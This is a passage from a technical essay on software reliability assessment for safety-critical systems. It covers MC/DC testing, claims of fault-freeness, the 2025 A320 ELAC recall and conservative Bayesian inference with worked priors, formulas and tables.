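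Suppose a programmer writes "and" instead of "or", so that the program shuts down only when pressure and temperature are both high. One test with all three conditions true and another with all three false would satisfy Level B, and the faulty program would pass both. MC/DC also requires a test with high temperature and normal pressure, in which the program fails to shut down.

But if the programmer forgets the temperature, the decision in the code has only two conditions, and three tests cover it completely. If the temperature is normal in all three, the program passes. Only a test based on the requirement would reveal the omission. Under DO-178, developers therefore derive their tests from the requirements and use coverage to find code that those tests missed.

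### A failure rate or a chance of having no faults

The example shows how MC/DC can find a particular kind of mistake, but it doesn't answer the earlier objection that nobody has shown why one more objective should make software a hundred times more reliable. According to Rushby, committees chose the objectives in meetings and by revising earlier versions. He considers the guidelines effective but writes that nobody has a good understanding of why.

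The objectives make better sense as evidence that the software is fault-free, a use that Rushby credits to Littlewood. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, add that a claim of fault-freeness may be easier to believe than a claim of a tiny failure rate. Someone claiming fault-freeness can point to a design simple enough for its developers to have got it right. Claiming a tiny failure rate instead seems to concede that the program probably has faults, perhaps because it is complex, and the claimant must then argue that they hardly matter.

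Industries have divided the burden differently. Early nuclear regulators seem to have presumed that protection software was faulty, so they relied on random testing to show a pfd below 10⁻³. By the test-length formula, that takes about 4,600 failure-free demands at 99% confidence. If they had accepted a 90% probability of fault-freeness, Rushby points out, testing would have had to show only that a faulty version's pfd was below 10⁻², which takes about 460 demands. (As before, multiplying the two figures requires care about correlated beliefs.)

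American aviation guidance seems to make the extreme assumption that faulty software is certain to fail. On that assumption, process evidence alone would have to justify a 99.9999999% probability that the software has no faults, which Rushby calls completely implausible. He suggests about 90%, supported by experience in flight.

A figure of 90% is far more modest than 10⁻⁹, but neither follows from the objectives. If an assessor certifies ten independent programs that each have a 90% chance of being fault-free, there is a 65% chance that at least one is faulty. Looking for faults in certified software should therefore provide some check on the figure.

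### Searching certified code for faults

British analysts examined the software of the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft after its suppliers had developed it to DO-178B Levels A and B. They used static analysis, which examines code without running it. In 2003 German reported that the analysis still found anomalies, a small proportion of which had implications for safety, and that there was no significant difference between the Level A and Level B software.

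That result casts some doubt on the view that Level A software is a hundred times more reliable than Level B, but doesn't refute it, because two programs with the same number of faults can have very different failure rates. It casts at least as much doubt on the fault-freeness reading. To judge that reading, though, an assessor would need to know how many programs had a dangerous fault, not how many anomalies the analysts found. The bug counts for verified systems have the same limitation.

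### The service record

The record in flight looks much better. Rushby wrote in 2017 that no aircraft accident or serious incident had been traced to a flaw in software development, although some had involved flawed requirements. By then the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights. If a single unchanged program had flown them all without a critical failure, the test-length formula would give 95% confidence that its critical failure rate was below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight.

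The A320's software did change, however. Directives listed by the US Department of Transportation required airlines to replace flight-control computers of standard L80 with those of standard L81, and later to install newer standards. The long record therefore covers a series of programs, each of which may have its own faults.

Backup channels can also hide failures. Zhao and colleagues note that Airbus flight controls have been used very extensively with apparently no critical failure, but that this could be because software failures were extremely rare or because the diverse channels tolerated them. Some faults are also discovered without an accident. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* describes one that could disengage the automated flight guidance during an aborted landing.

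### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, reports that the drop lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to the copy of the American investigators' findings in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025).

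The airline traced the event to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll. On 28 November Airbus announced that one type of ELAC hardware running software version L104 was vulnerable to solar flares. According to Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*, the company explained that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls need. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

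European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, and American regulators followed the same day. Replacing L104 meant going back to version L103+ (AeroInside, *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*). The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half the A320 family in service (Reporter.gr, *Συναγερμός για 6.000 Airbus λόγω ευπάθειας στο λογισμικό ελέγχου*). Most needed only a quick update, but people familiar with the matter said about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware (Fortune, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, 2025).

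The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, released on 29 January 2026, was more cautious than the recall. It recorded that Airbus had identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a "possible contributing factor", but it did not establish Airbus's solar explanation as the cause, and it left the investigation open.

If the explanation is right, the event's significance depends on what counts as a software fault. A particle flipping a bit in memory is a chance hardware event that can upset a program that meets its specification exactly. But engineers have long known about such upsets. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter, SCSC (2026), refers to guidance accompanying DO-178 that recommends software that detects and corrects corrupted data. If L104 lacked protection it needed, it had a design fault and was not fault-free in the sense that matters for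 safety. Whether the event would also break Rushby's clean record for software development depends on whether L104's written requirements called for that protection.

The recall also weakens arguments from a good record. One engineer in the online discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall* was astonished that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The same message cites a statement by Thales, which makes the ELAC, that the function in question is supported by software Thales is not responsible for. An assessor who wanted to treat L104 and its predecessors as products of a single process would have to find out who wrote each part and whether that had changed.

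### From development quality to a pfd

One way to get a number from process evidence is to estimate how many faults the developers introduced and how many they removed. NUREG/CR-7233, a Brookhaven National Laboratory report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, does this for nuclear protection systems with a *Bayesian network*. This is a diagram with arrows from each uncertain quantity to those it influences, and probabilities for every arrow.

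Brookhaven's network starts with the quality of the work in each phase of development, from writing the requirements to installation. That quality affects how many faults people introduce and how many their checks catch. The network then derives a probability of failure on demand (pfd) from the faults that remain. Its inputs include the size of the program and a good deal of expert judgement about how well the developers worked and how much difference that makes.

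In a simplified example with invented numbers, the developers of a shutdown program introduce 20 faults on average. Reviews catch 80% of them, which leaves four, and testing catches 75% of those, which leaves one. If the average remaining fault causes a failure on one demand in 10,000, the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 10⁻⁴.

The same estimate gives a probability that the software is free of faults. If the number of remaining faults follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare and independent events, a mean of one gives a probability of e⁻¹, or about 37%, that none remain. A 90% probability would require a mean of about 0.1.

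These results are very sensitive to the experts' judgements. If reviews and tests each miss twice as many faults as the experts thought, the mean number of faults rises from one to four, and the probability of fault-freeness drops from 37% to 2%. The step from the number of faults to the pfd is even weaker. Littlewood and Strigini cited data showing that many faults cause errors extremely rarely, so an assumed average size could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

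A network like this is useful for comparing two projects or finding which judgement matters most. It cannot confirm that better work leads to fewer faults, because the experts assumed this when they drew the arrows.

### Learning from earlier products

A company may instead ask a regulator to trust its new product because its earlier ones never failed. Zhao and colleagues turned this argument into a calculation. They treat each product as a random draw from the development process, which has an unknown probability θ of producing a fault-free product. The assessor can learn about θ from k earlier products that have each met n demands without failing.

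In the simplest version of the model, every faulty product has the same pfd, π. The probability that one random product gets through n demands without failing is

θ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)ⁿ.

The probability that all k products have clean records is this expression raised to the power k. With π = 0.001 and n = 10,000, a faulty product has less than one chance in 20,000 of a clean record, so the probability of k clean records is almost exactly θᵏ.

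Few assessors could justify a complete prior for θ, so the method requires only two statements about it. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor gives a 5% probability that θ is below 0.9 and a 10% probability that it is below 0.99. Of the many priors that fit these statements, the least favourable to the claim that θ is at least 0.9 puts 5% of the probability just below 0.9, another 5% at 0.9 and the remaining 90% at 0.99. The first 5% is as close to 0.9 as possible without satisfying the claim, and the rest is at the lowest values the two statements allow.

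Now suppose that ten earlier products have clean records. That has a probability of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 if θ is 0.9 and 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 if θ is 0.99. Bayes' rule gives the remaining doubt that θ reaches 0.9:

(0.05 × 0.349) / (0.10 × 0.349 + 0.90 × 0.904) = 0.021.

The doubt has fallen from 5% to 2.1%. With 50 products it falls to 0.05%. The number of products matters far more than the length of each record. Fifty products with 10,000 demands each reduce the doubt much more than ten products with a million demands each, which still leave it at 2.1%.

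Even complete confidence that θ is at least 0.9 leaves up to a 10% chance that the new product is faulty. To meet the monitor's 5% allowance, θ would have to be at least 0.95. Without a prior, an assessor would need 59 earlier products to support 0.95 at 95% confidence, even if the assessor somehow knew that all of them were fault-free. Ten would support only 0.74. Few companies have built 59 similar protection systems, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that many assessors will have as many as 50.

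### Were the earlier products fault-free?

The assessor usually knows only that the earlier products did not fail. In the simple model, if a faulty product's pfd is 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³, it has a 99% chance of handling 10,000 demands without failing. Ten clean records then reduce the doubt only from 5% to 4.96%.

The full model of Zhao and colleagues drops the assumption that all faulty products are equally bad. It adds a quantity R, the probability that a random product is faulty but still handles n demands without failing. The probability of k clean records becomes (θ + R)ᵏ, so a good record may be due to a high θ or a high R. The assessor therefore also has to state a belief about R and set an upper limit on it.

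The result can depend on that limit. In one example, a regulator starts with a 10% doubt that θ reaches 0.9 and then learns of 50 products without a failure. If the regulator is sure that R is below 0.0098, the doubt falls to 0.12%. If R could be as high as 0.098, the doubt rises to 11%. This counterintuitive rise follows from the least favourable prior, which allows for a process where slightly under 90% of products are fault-free and almost all the others are too reliable to fail in n demands. Fifty products without a failure fit such a process very well.

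A belief about R combines how likely a product is to be faulty with how small its faults would be, and Zhao and colleagues admit that experts will find such a belief hard to state. A regulator and a company can at least use the model to see where they disagree. In the paper's examples, the limit on R and the initial doubt about θ affected the result most.

### Does the new product resemble them?

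The model also assumes that the new product and the earlier ones are random draws from the same process. Zhao and colleagues find this assumption most convincing for a product line in which the same team uses the same methods and tools, with budgets and deadlines set in the same way. An assessor could get a larger sample by including every product that any company had developed to the same standard, but would lose useful information by ignoring that some companies are better than others and some applications are harder.

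An assessor can also collect more cases by counting installations instead of products. If one component runs in many industrial plants, each with its own operational profile, the assessor can treat the next plant as another draw from the same population. This may give many cases, provided the new plant is similar to the others.

Leaving out products that failed can also invalidate the argument. The model doesn't account for such products, and a company might be tempted to omit them. Suppose one of ten products turned out to be faulty. The probability of exactly one faulty product in ten is 39% if θ is 0.9 but only 9% if θ is 0.99, so the complete record favours the worse process by more than four to one. Without the faulty product, the other nine would favour the better process. Anyone who uses the A320's flight-control software as evidence of a good process therefore has to include L104.

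### Keeping the doubts with the claim

An *assurance case* sets out the argument for a claim step by step, together with the evidence, so readers can see all these doubts, which a single probability would hide. It is usually a tree, with the main claim at the top, more specific claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

Rushby treats two kinds of step differently. Where a claim depends on other claims, those claims together should logically imply it. Where a claim depends directly on evidence, the assessor has to judge how strong the evidence is. One measure for this compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

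[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)].

The measure is zero if the evidence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, and one if the evidence could not occur with a false claim. Rushby applied it to a program that had passed both testing and formal verification. When he added an expert's opinion that the specification was clear enough to test against, the measure rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The evidence had been about three times as probable if the claim was true as if it was false, and was now about seven times as probable. The probability that the program was correct hardly changed. The opinion mattered because a test provides little evidence if the oracle used to judge its results is wrong.

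A *defeater* is a reason why a step in the argument might fail. For example, test results from a different version of the software do not support a claim about the installed version. People who write assurance cases tend to look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, so Rushby wants reviewers with different points of view to search for defeaters. The developers can then improve the argument or explain why the objection fails, and they should keep both the objection and the answer in the case.

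Bloomfield and Rushby have developed this approach further under the name Assurance 2.0. They assess confidence by asking how strongly the argument supports the claim, whether the argument has survived attempts to defeat it, and what doubts remain. Some of these *residual doubts* may be impossible to remove, so the developers have to judge the risk each one poses and decide whether that risk is acceptable.

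Suppose the team supports its 5% allowance for the safety monitor partly with ten earlier monitors that never failed. The case might record these doubts.

| Possible defeater | Evidence that could answer it | Doubt that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier monitor has a fault that no demand has yet activated | Number of demands on each monitor; static analysis of its code | Faults that are rarely activated and hard to see in the code |
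| A monitor failed and nobody reported it | Audit of the plants' incident records | Failures that went unnoticed |
| The team left out an unsuccessful product | Complete list of deliveries and recalls | Projects abandoned before delivery |
| The new monitor differs from the others | Comparison of staff, tools, size and deadlines | Effects of a new type of sensor |

The assessor can then estimate the remaining doubt as a probability and add it to the earlier total. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the new sensor makes the comparison with the old monitors worthless. If the assessor conservatively treats the new monitor as faulty in that case, the total doubt rises from about 6% to 9%, so the prior probability that the monitor is fault-free falls from 94% to 91%.

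## Combine the prior with failure-free operation

The safety monitor starts with a 91% probability of being fault-free, and each demand it handles correctly makes a large fault less likely. Calculating how much less likely with Bayes' rule requires a prior over every possible pfd, but the assessor has justified only one point of that prior.

### Why a full prior is hard to justify

Strigini and Povyakalo argue that people judge probabilities well when they make predictions often and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products in a career. Hardly any of them fail on most demands, and the reliable ones don't fail often enough for the expert to learn their true pfd. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) adds that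 experts struggle to give even one or two points of the distribution.

An assessor with no idea how bad a faulty program would be might treat every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This uniform prior becomes very optimistic once the program passes some tests, although it looks cautious beforehand because it implies that a faulty program would fail on half of all demands on average. With a 90% probability of fault-freeness, the chance of failure on the next demand falls from 5% before any tests to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ after 10,000 demands without a failure.

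The uniform prior gives a faulty program only one chance in 10,000 of having a pfd below 10⁻⁴. Under this prior, nearly every faulty program would have failed during the tests, so a clean record seems to rule out faults almost completely. But the data Littlewood and Strigini cited show that faults small enough to survive testing can be common.

With *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Zhao and colleagues used to learn from earlier products, the assessor doesn't have to invent a full prior. Here the assessor's *partial prior* may be just "90% probability of being fault-free", and the method again gives the least favourable result among all the priors that fit it.

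### What a small remaining doubt can do

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a program's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and has no view about the other 1%. The least favourable prior puts the 99% at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the 1% at a pfd of 1, where the program always fails. The mean pfd, which is also the probability of failure on the next demand, is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

That is a thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. For a claim y with doubt x, Bishop and colleagues give the bound as x + y − xy. Making the claim stricter hardly lowers the bound, because it can never be smaller than the doubt.

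They had a real case in mind. The Sizewell B reactor has a software-based protection system alongside a simpler hardware one. The software was originally supposed to have a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the plant's wider safety case then showed that 10⁻³ would be sufficient. At one stage, the reasoning seems to have been that people were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, so they could claim 10⁻³ and treat it as certain. By the formula, this would have required 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. (Later testing of the software supported 10⁻³ directly.)

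In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) suggested looking for "backup claims", which would still hold if the main claim turned out to be wrong. If a system has a 90% chance of meeting a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁷ and a 10% chance of having one of 10⁻², its overall failure probability is about 10⁻³, like that of the avionics described earlier. If the assessor could show that the failure probability was no worse than 10⁻⁴ even if the main claim was wrong, the overall figure would fall to about 10⁻⁵.

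Even a little failure-free operation helps, because it rules out the most extreme possibilities. For example, Bishop and colleagues start with 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.0005. The upper bound on the probability of failure on the next demand is then 0.0105. It falls to 0.0030 after one successful demand, 0.00057 after 50 and 0.000504 after 1,000. It can never go below 0.0005, because the least favourable prior puts the whole 99% at that value. If the assessor can assign 90 of those 99 percentage points to the software being fault-free, this limit no longer applies, and 1,000 successful demands lower the bound to 0.000032.

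### Deriving the least favourable prior

Strigini and Povyakalo worked out what an assessor can conclude from only the probability P that a program is fault-free. After the program has handled T independent demands without failing, the assessor wants the probability that it will also handle the next t, which this section calls its reliability. By Bayes' rule, reliability is the prior probability of handling T + t demands divided by the prior probability of handling T.

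A fault-free program handles any number of demands. A faulty one with pfd Q handles T of them with probability (1 − Q)^T. If E stands for the average over whatever the assessor believes about Q, the reliability is

[P + (1 − P) E(1 − Q)^(T+t)] / [P + (1 − P) E(1 − Q)^T].

The assessor cannot say how Q is distributed, but assuming a single value is more pessimistic than assuming any spread of values with the same probability of passing the first test. Suppose a faulty program is equally likely to have a pfd of 0.2 or 0.8. It passes one test with probability (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, and two tests with probability (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. A faulty program with a pfd of exactly 0.5 also passes one test with probability 0.5, but it passes two with probability only 0.25.

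When the possible pfds are spread out, the tests act as a filter. A program that passes is more likely to be one of the better ones, so its prospects improve. With a single value there is nothing to filter. Strigini and Povyakalo use Hölder's inequality to prove that this holds for any distribution and any T and t. For each distribution there is a single value q that makes the first T successes exactly as probable and the next t no more probable. The least favourable prior therefore has a probability P at zero and 1 − P at one value q, and the reliability is

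R(q) = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T+t)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

The last step is to find the q that minimizes R(q). The table shows the results for P = 0.9 when a program has handled 1,000 demands and must handle another 1,000.

| pfd if faulty (q) | Chance that a faulty program passes the first 1,000 | Probability of being faulty after passing | Chance of a failure in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
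| 0.00001 | 99% | 9.9% | 0.10% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 9.1% | 0.87% |
| 0.00072 | 49% | 5.1% | 2.63% |
| 0.001 | 37% | 3.9% | 2.48% |
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |

The predicted reliability is lowest at an intermediate q, small enough that the fault had a fair chance of escaping notice so far and large enough that it has a fair chance of causing a failure soon. If q is very small, the program may well be faulty, but the fault will probably not show up in the next 1,000 demands either. A fault with a large q would be serious, but the first 1,000 demands would almost certainly have revealed it. At both extremes, q = 0 and q = 1, the predicted reliability is exactly 1.

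### Worked results

If the past and future periods are equally long, the reliability is R = (c + u²)/(c + u), where u = (1 − q)^T is the chance that a faulty program survived the past period and c is the odds P/(1 − P). The derivative with respect to u is zero when u² + 2cu − c = 0, so R reaches its minimum at u = √(c² + c) − c, where it equals 2u.

For P = 0.5, c is 1 and the reliability is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. For P = 0.9, c is 9 and the reliability is 2(√90 − 9), or about 0.97. The length of the past and future periods doesn't matter as long as they are equal. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety system in a car model with a 50% probability of being fault-free. If the whole fleet has driven for a year without a failure of that system, the chance of another such year is more than 80%, provided the fleet stays the same size.

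In general, only P and the ratio t/T affect the result, because any q between 0 and 1 corresponds to some u between 0 and 1. The table below gives the highest possible probability of at least one failure in the next t demands.

| Future demands as a multiple of past ones (t/T) | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 | P = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28% | 0.039% | 0.0037% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.37% | 0.035% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.6% | 0.25% |
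| 10 | 40% | 7.3% | 0.72% |
| No limit | 50% | 10% | 1% |

The car fleet moves up the first column as it gains experience. After ten years without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next year is at most 2.6%, compared with 17% after one year. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing a new type of system this way, using safe operation on a small scale to support operation on a larger one.

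When t is much smaller than T, a simple approximation replaces the search for q. The probability of a failure in the next t demands is

(1 − P)(1 − q)^T [1 − (1 − q)^t] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

The bracket in the numerator is at most tq. Dropping the second term of the denominator can only make the fraction larger. This leaves (1 − P)/P × t × q(1 − q)^T. The product q(1 − q)^T is largest when q is 1/(T + 1), and it is never more than 1/(eT), where e is 2.718. Hence

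P(failure in the next t demands) ≤ (1 − P)t / (P × e × T).

Every step errs on the high side, so the result is always a valid bound, although a loose one when t is large or P is small. For P = 0.9, T = 10,000 and a single future demand, it gives 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ from the exact minimisation. As a check, Bishop and colleagues report 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the exact value, for the same P and a tenth as many demands (1,000). The uniform prior gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,500 times lower than the exact value, and that whole difference depends on an assumption the assessor had no grounds for.

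In this approximation, halving the odds against fault-freeness, (1 − P)/P, has the same effect as doubling the number of tests. Bringing the probability of failure on the next demand below 10⁻⁴ takes about 390 successful demands when P = 0.9 and about 2,800 when P = 0.5.

Testing alone required 46,000 demands to support 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. That is a stronger claim because it limits the pfd itself, not an average over the assessor's uncertainty. Much of the reduction in testing comes from the prior, so an unjustified P makes the result optimistic even if the rest of the calculation is conservative. The bound gets worse as P falls, so an assessor who is unsure about P should use the lowest value that seems defensible.

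The safety monitor has P = 0.91. Suppose it passes 10,000 simulated demands and will face about 100 at the plant over its lifetime. The probability that it fails on any of those 100 is then at most 0.035%, compared with 9% from the prior alone.

### A very long future

Testing helps less when a program faces more future demands than it has already passed. Suppose a program with P = 0.9 has passed 10,000 demands and has to handle a million more. The bound on the probability of a failure is 9.5%, barely below the original 10%. The bound is reached when a faulty program has a pfd of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. A program with that pfd had a 95% chance of passing the 10,000 demands, so passing them is only weak evidence that the program isn't faulty, and it is almost certain to fail at least once in the next million.

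As t grows without limit, the worst q approaches zero and the reliability falls towards P. No finite record can improve on the prior over an unlimited future, because a fault can always be small enough to have escaped the record and still cause a failure eventually. The assessor can still rely on the 90%, which holds for any number of demands.

### After a single failure

One failure reduces the probability of fault-freeness to zero, since a fault-free program cannot fail. The assessor has not specified how bad a faulty program would be, so the least favourable pfd can now be arbitrarily close to 1, and the reliability bound drops to zero. This happens even if the program handled a million demands before the failure.

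Bayes' rule compares only the possibilities that a prior allows, which can lead to the seemingly absurd suspicion that a program with a million successes fails almost every time. If a prior allows only a pfd of 0 or 0.99, a failure rules out 0 and leaves 0.99, however badly that value fits the million successes. The partial prior does not exclude such a prior, so the analysis has to include it.

Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage because it matches what people do. If a product reputed to be practically free of design faults fails, and the design may be the cause, its operators normally take it out of service. The developers may then find and repair the fault, which creates a new product with a new prior. Or they may show that the design was not the cause, or that the fault causes failures rarely enough to be acceptable. In all these cases, they abandon the old argument.

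The A320 recall followed this pattern. The defence is convincing about fault-freeness but less so about the pfd, because a million successes are still good evidence that the program seldom fails. To use that evidence, the assessor must have said more about faulty versions beforehand.

### Stating the prior by intervals

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the problem for an assessor who can specify more of the prior. The assessor divides the range of possible pfds into intervals and gives a probability for each, without saying how that probability is distributed within the interval. Strigini and Povyakalo's result is the special case in which the assessor gives a probability that the pfd is exactly zero and treats all other values as one interval.

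The least favourable prior again puts the probability of each interval at a single point. If there have been no failures, there is one critical pfd, y*, that attracts all of these points. In the interval that contains y*, the probability sits at y* itself. Intervals below it have theirs at the upper end and intervals above it at the lower end, so each is as close to y* as its limits allow. The critical value and the resulting reliability R are linked by

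R = (1 − y*)^t × (T + t)/T.

A computer can find them by repeated correction. It starts with a guess for R, finds y* from the formula, places the probabilities, calculates the resulting reliability and uses that as the next guess. Salako and Muhammad report that this converged quickly in every case they tried. With t = T, the formula gives 2(1 − y*)^T, which matches the 2u found in the earlier examples.

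For example, an assessor might support a backup claim for a program by stating three probabilities: 90% that it is fault-free, 9% that it has a fault but a pfd no higher than 10⁻⁴, and 1% that its pfd is higher. After 1,000 successful demands, y* is about 0.00101, so the worst case puts the 9% at a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and the 1% at 0.00101. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, less than a third of the 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ bound that follows from the 90% alone.

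The unstated parts of a prior can greatly affect how much testing is needed, as Salako and Muhammad showed with a uniform prior that has no special probability of fault-freeness. With the full uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 past demands without a failure to be 99% sure that a program will handle 46 future demands. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the prior's probabilities for pfds below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Under the least favourable prior with those three probabilities, the required number rose to 46,861. The uniform prior spreads the probability above 10⁻⁴ evenly up to 1, and testing quickly rules out most of that range. The least favourable prior concentrates it at about 0.00024, which takes many more tests to rule out.

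The interval method can also handle failures, if the assessor has made enough statements. Suppose the prior gives 90% to fault-freeness, 9% to pfds up to 10⁻⁶, 0.9% to those between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and the rest to higher ones. A failure eliminates the 90%. It may also eliminate the 9%, because all of those pfds could be so close to zero that a failure would be practically impossible. The 0.9% remains, because its pfds have a lower limit as well as an upper one. With enough further successes, the probability of handling another 10,000 demands without failure can rise back towards (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000, or about 0.905. If the upper limit of that interval were 10⁻³ instead, the probability could never exceed 0.00005.

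Researchers disagree somewhat about what to do with the old record after a repair. Strigini and Povyakalo would start again with a new prior. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. In the 46-demand example, one failure raises the total to 9,229 for the full uniform prior, roughly double, and to 52,320 for the three-interval version. Keeping the record seems safer when nobody can show that the repair introduced no new fault.

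### Almost fault-free

Some assessors will object that they can never claim a pfd of exactly zero. As the previous section showed, a history of clean products cannot distinguish fault-free products from those with very small faults. To meet this objection, Strigini and Povyakalo accept *quasi-fault-freeness*, meaning a pfd so close to zero that it hardly matters over the system's life. They move the probability P from zero to a tiny pfd, ε, and then search for the worst q as before.

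This changes little if the system will face few enough future demands. With P = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁸ and 10,000 demands in both the past and the future, the bound on the probability of a failure rises from 2.63% to 2.64%. But over a billion demands, a program with a pfd of 10⁻⁸ would fail about ten times on average, so the claim would no longer give assurance against failure. An assessor who does not claim exact fault-freeness therefore has to state the system's expected number of lifetime demands.

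In exchange, the claim becomes easier to support, because an earlier product that has survived long use and close scrutiny can count as good evidence even if it has a negligible fault. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to systems with two channels. A claim of near-perfection should also suit trained classifiers better than a claim of perfection.

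### Can operation show that a program is fault-free?

Besides using successful demands to predict future ones, an assessor might want to know how much they raise the probability that the software is fault-free, for instance to apply that probability to another plant. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) found in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* that successful demands raise it surprisingly little.

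Their assessor makes two statements. The program has a probability θ of being fault-free and a probability x of having a pfd above some value y. The remainder, 1 − x − θ, lies somewhere between zero and y. For this question, the least favourable prior puts that remainder as close to zero as possible, because a program with an almost vanishing pfd passes every test that a fault-free one does. After n successes, the probability of fault-freeness is at least

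θ / [1 − x + x(1 − y)^n].

As n grows, the last term disappears and the bound approaches θ/(1 − x). With θ = 0.9, x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, it cannot exceed 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%. If the assessor states only θ, no number of successes raises the bound above θ. The tests can still greatly reduce the predicted chance of failure, because a fault with a tiny pfd makes a claim of fault-freeness false but is very unlikely to cause a failure over any ordinary lifetime.

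In 2011, Bishop and colleagues concluded more optimistically that enough successes could bring confidence in fault-freeness arbitrarily close to certainty. But they calculated that confidence with the prior that is least favourable for a different quantity, the probability of failure on the next demand. For θ = 0.9, x = 0.05, y = 0.0005 and 1,000 successes, they obtained 96.3%, while the formula above gives 91.8%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that using the worst-case prior for one question to answer another always errs towards optimism.

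Zhao and colleagues thought their own result was too pessimistic to be useful in practice, and asked whether any reasonable person would hold the beliefs behind it. Someone may well think there is a 50% chance that a pfd is exactly zero, but hardly anyone would think there is a 20% chance that it is exactly 0.1234. They therefore proposed "pruning" the priors by removing those that concentrate probability at a point other than zero. For illustration, they went further and allowed only smooth, single-peaked curves from the beta family, a flexible group of distributions between 0 and 1. The table compares the results for θ = 0.9, x = 0.05 and y = 0.001.

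| Successful demands | Fault-free, any prior that fits | Fault-free, single-peaked beta curves only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| 10,000 | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 94.7% | 99.9% |

The improvement comes entirely from the extra assumption. A smooth curve cannot concentrate all of its probability next to zero, so successes gradually distinguish a fault-free program from a nearly fault-free one. Zhao and colleagues admit that a regulator could reasonably reject the beta family. They also insist that the assessor prune the priors before seeing the test results, because afterwards it would be too easy to discard those that gave an inconvenient answer.

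### The difference from robust Bayesian analysis

Statisticians have studied sets of priors for decades under the name *robust Bayesian analysis*. It uses much of the same mathematics, but it calculates the most favourable result as well as the least favourable one. The gap between them shows how strongly the conclusion depends on the choice of prior. For P = 0.9 and equal past and future periods, the reliability lies between 0.974 and 1. If the gap is small enough for the purpose, the analyst does not need to worry about the exact prior.

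Conservative inference compares only the lower figure with the requirement. On this evidence, the assessor can accept the system if it needs a reliability of 0.95 but not if it needs 0.99, even though the true reliability may well be 1. Salako and Muhammad describe this as a special case of a known decision rule that judges each option by its worst expected outcome. They suggest extending their method with a related approach, *imprecise probability*, which would let the assessor give a range for P itself, such as 85% to 95%.

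According to Salako and Muhammad, the least favourable prior shows how bad things could be if the assessor's original statements were true and nothing else were known. The assessor believes only those statements, so it is no objection to the prior that nobody believes a faulty program must have a pfd of exactly 0.00072. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that the result may be too pessimistic to be useful, and they recommend using a more specific prior when there are strong reasons for it. A regulator can then compare the two results to see how much of a company's claim depends on the more specific prior.

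## Check the assumptions and carry the claim across changes

The bound of 0.035% for the safety monitor holds only if the 10,000 simulated demands were independent and the plant runs the tested program on the same mix of demands. An assessor can rarely be certain of either condition. Recent work assigns a probability to such doubts and includes them in the search for the least favourable result.

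### Tests that succeed or fail together

Tests are independent if, for a given pfd, the result of one does not affect the chance of failure on the next. Real failures often come in runs. A pressure that drifts into a range the program mishandles may stay there for many readings, or one failure may corrupt the program's internal state and cause another. Resetting the program and the simulated plant between tests makes independence more plausible.

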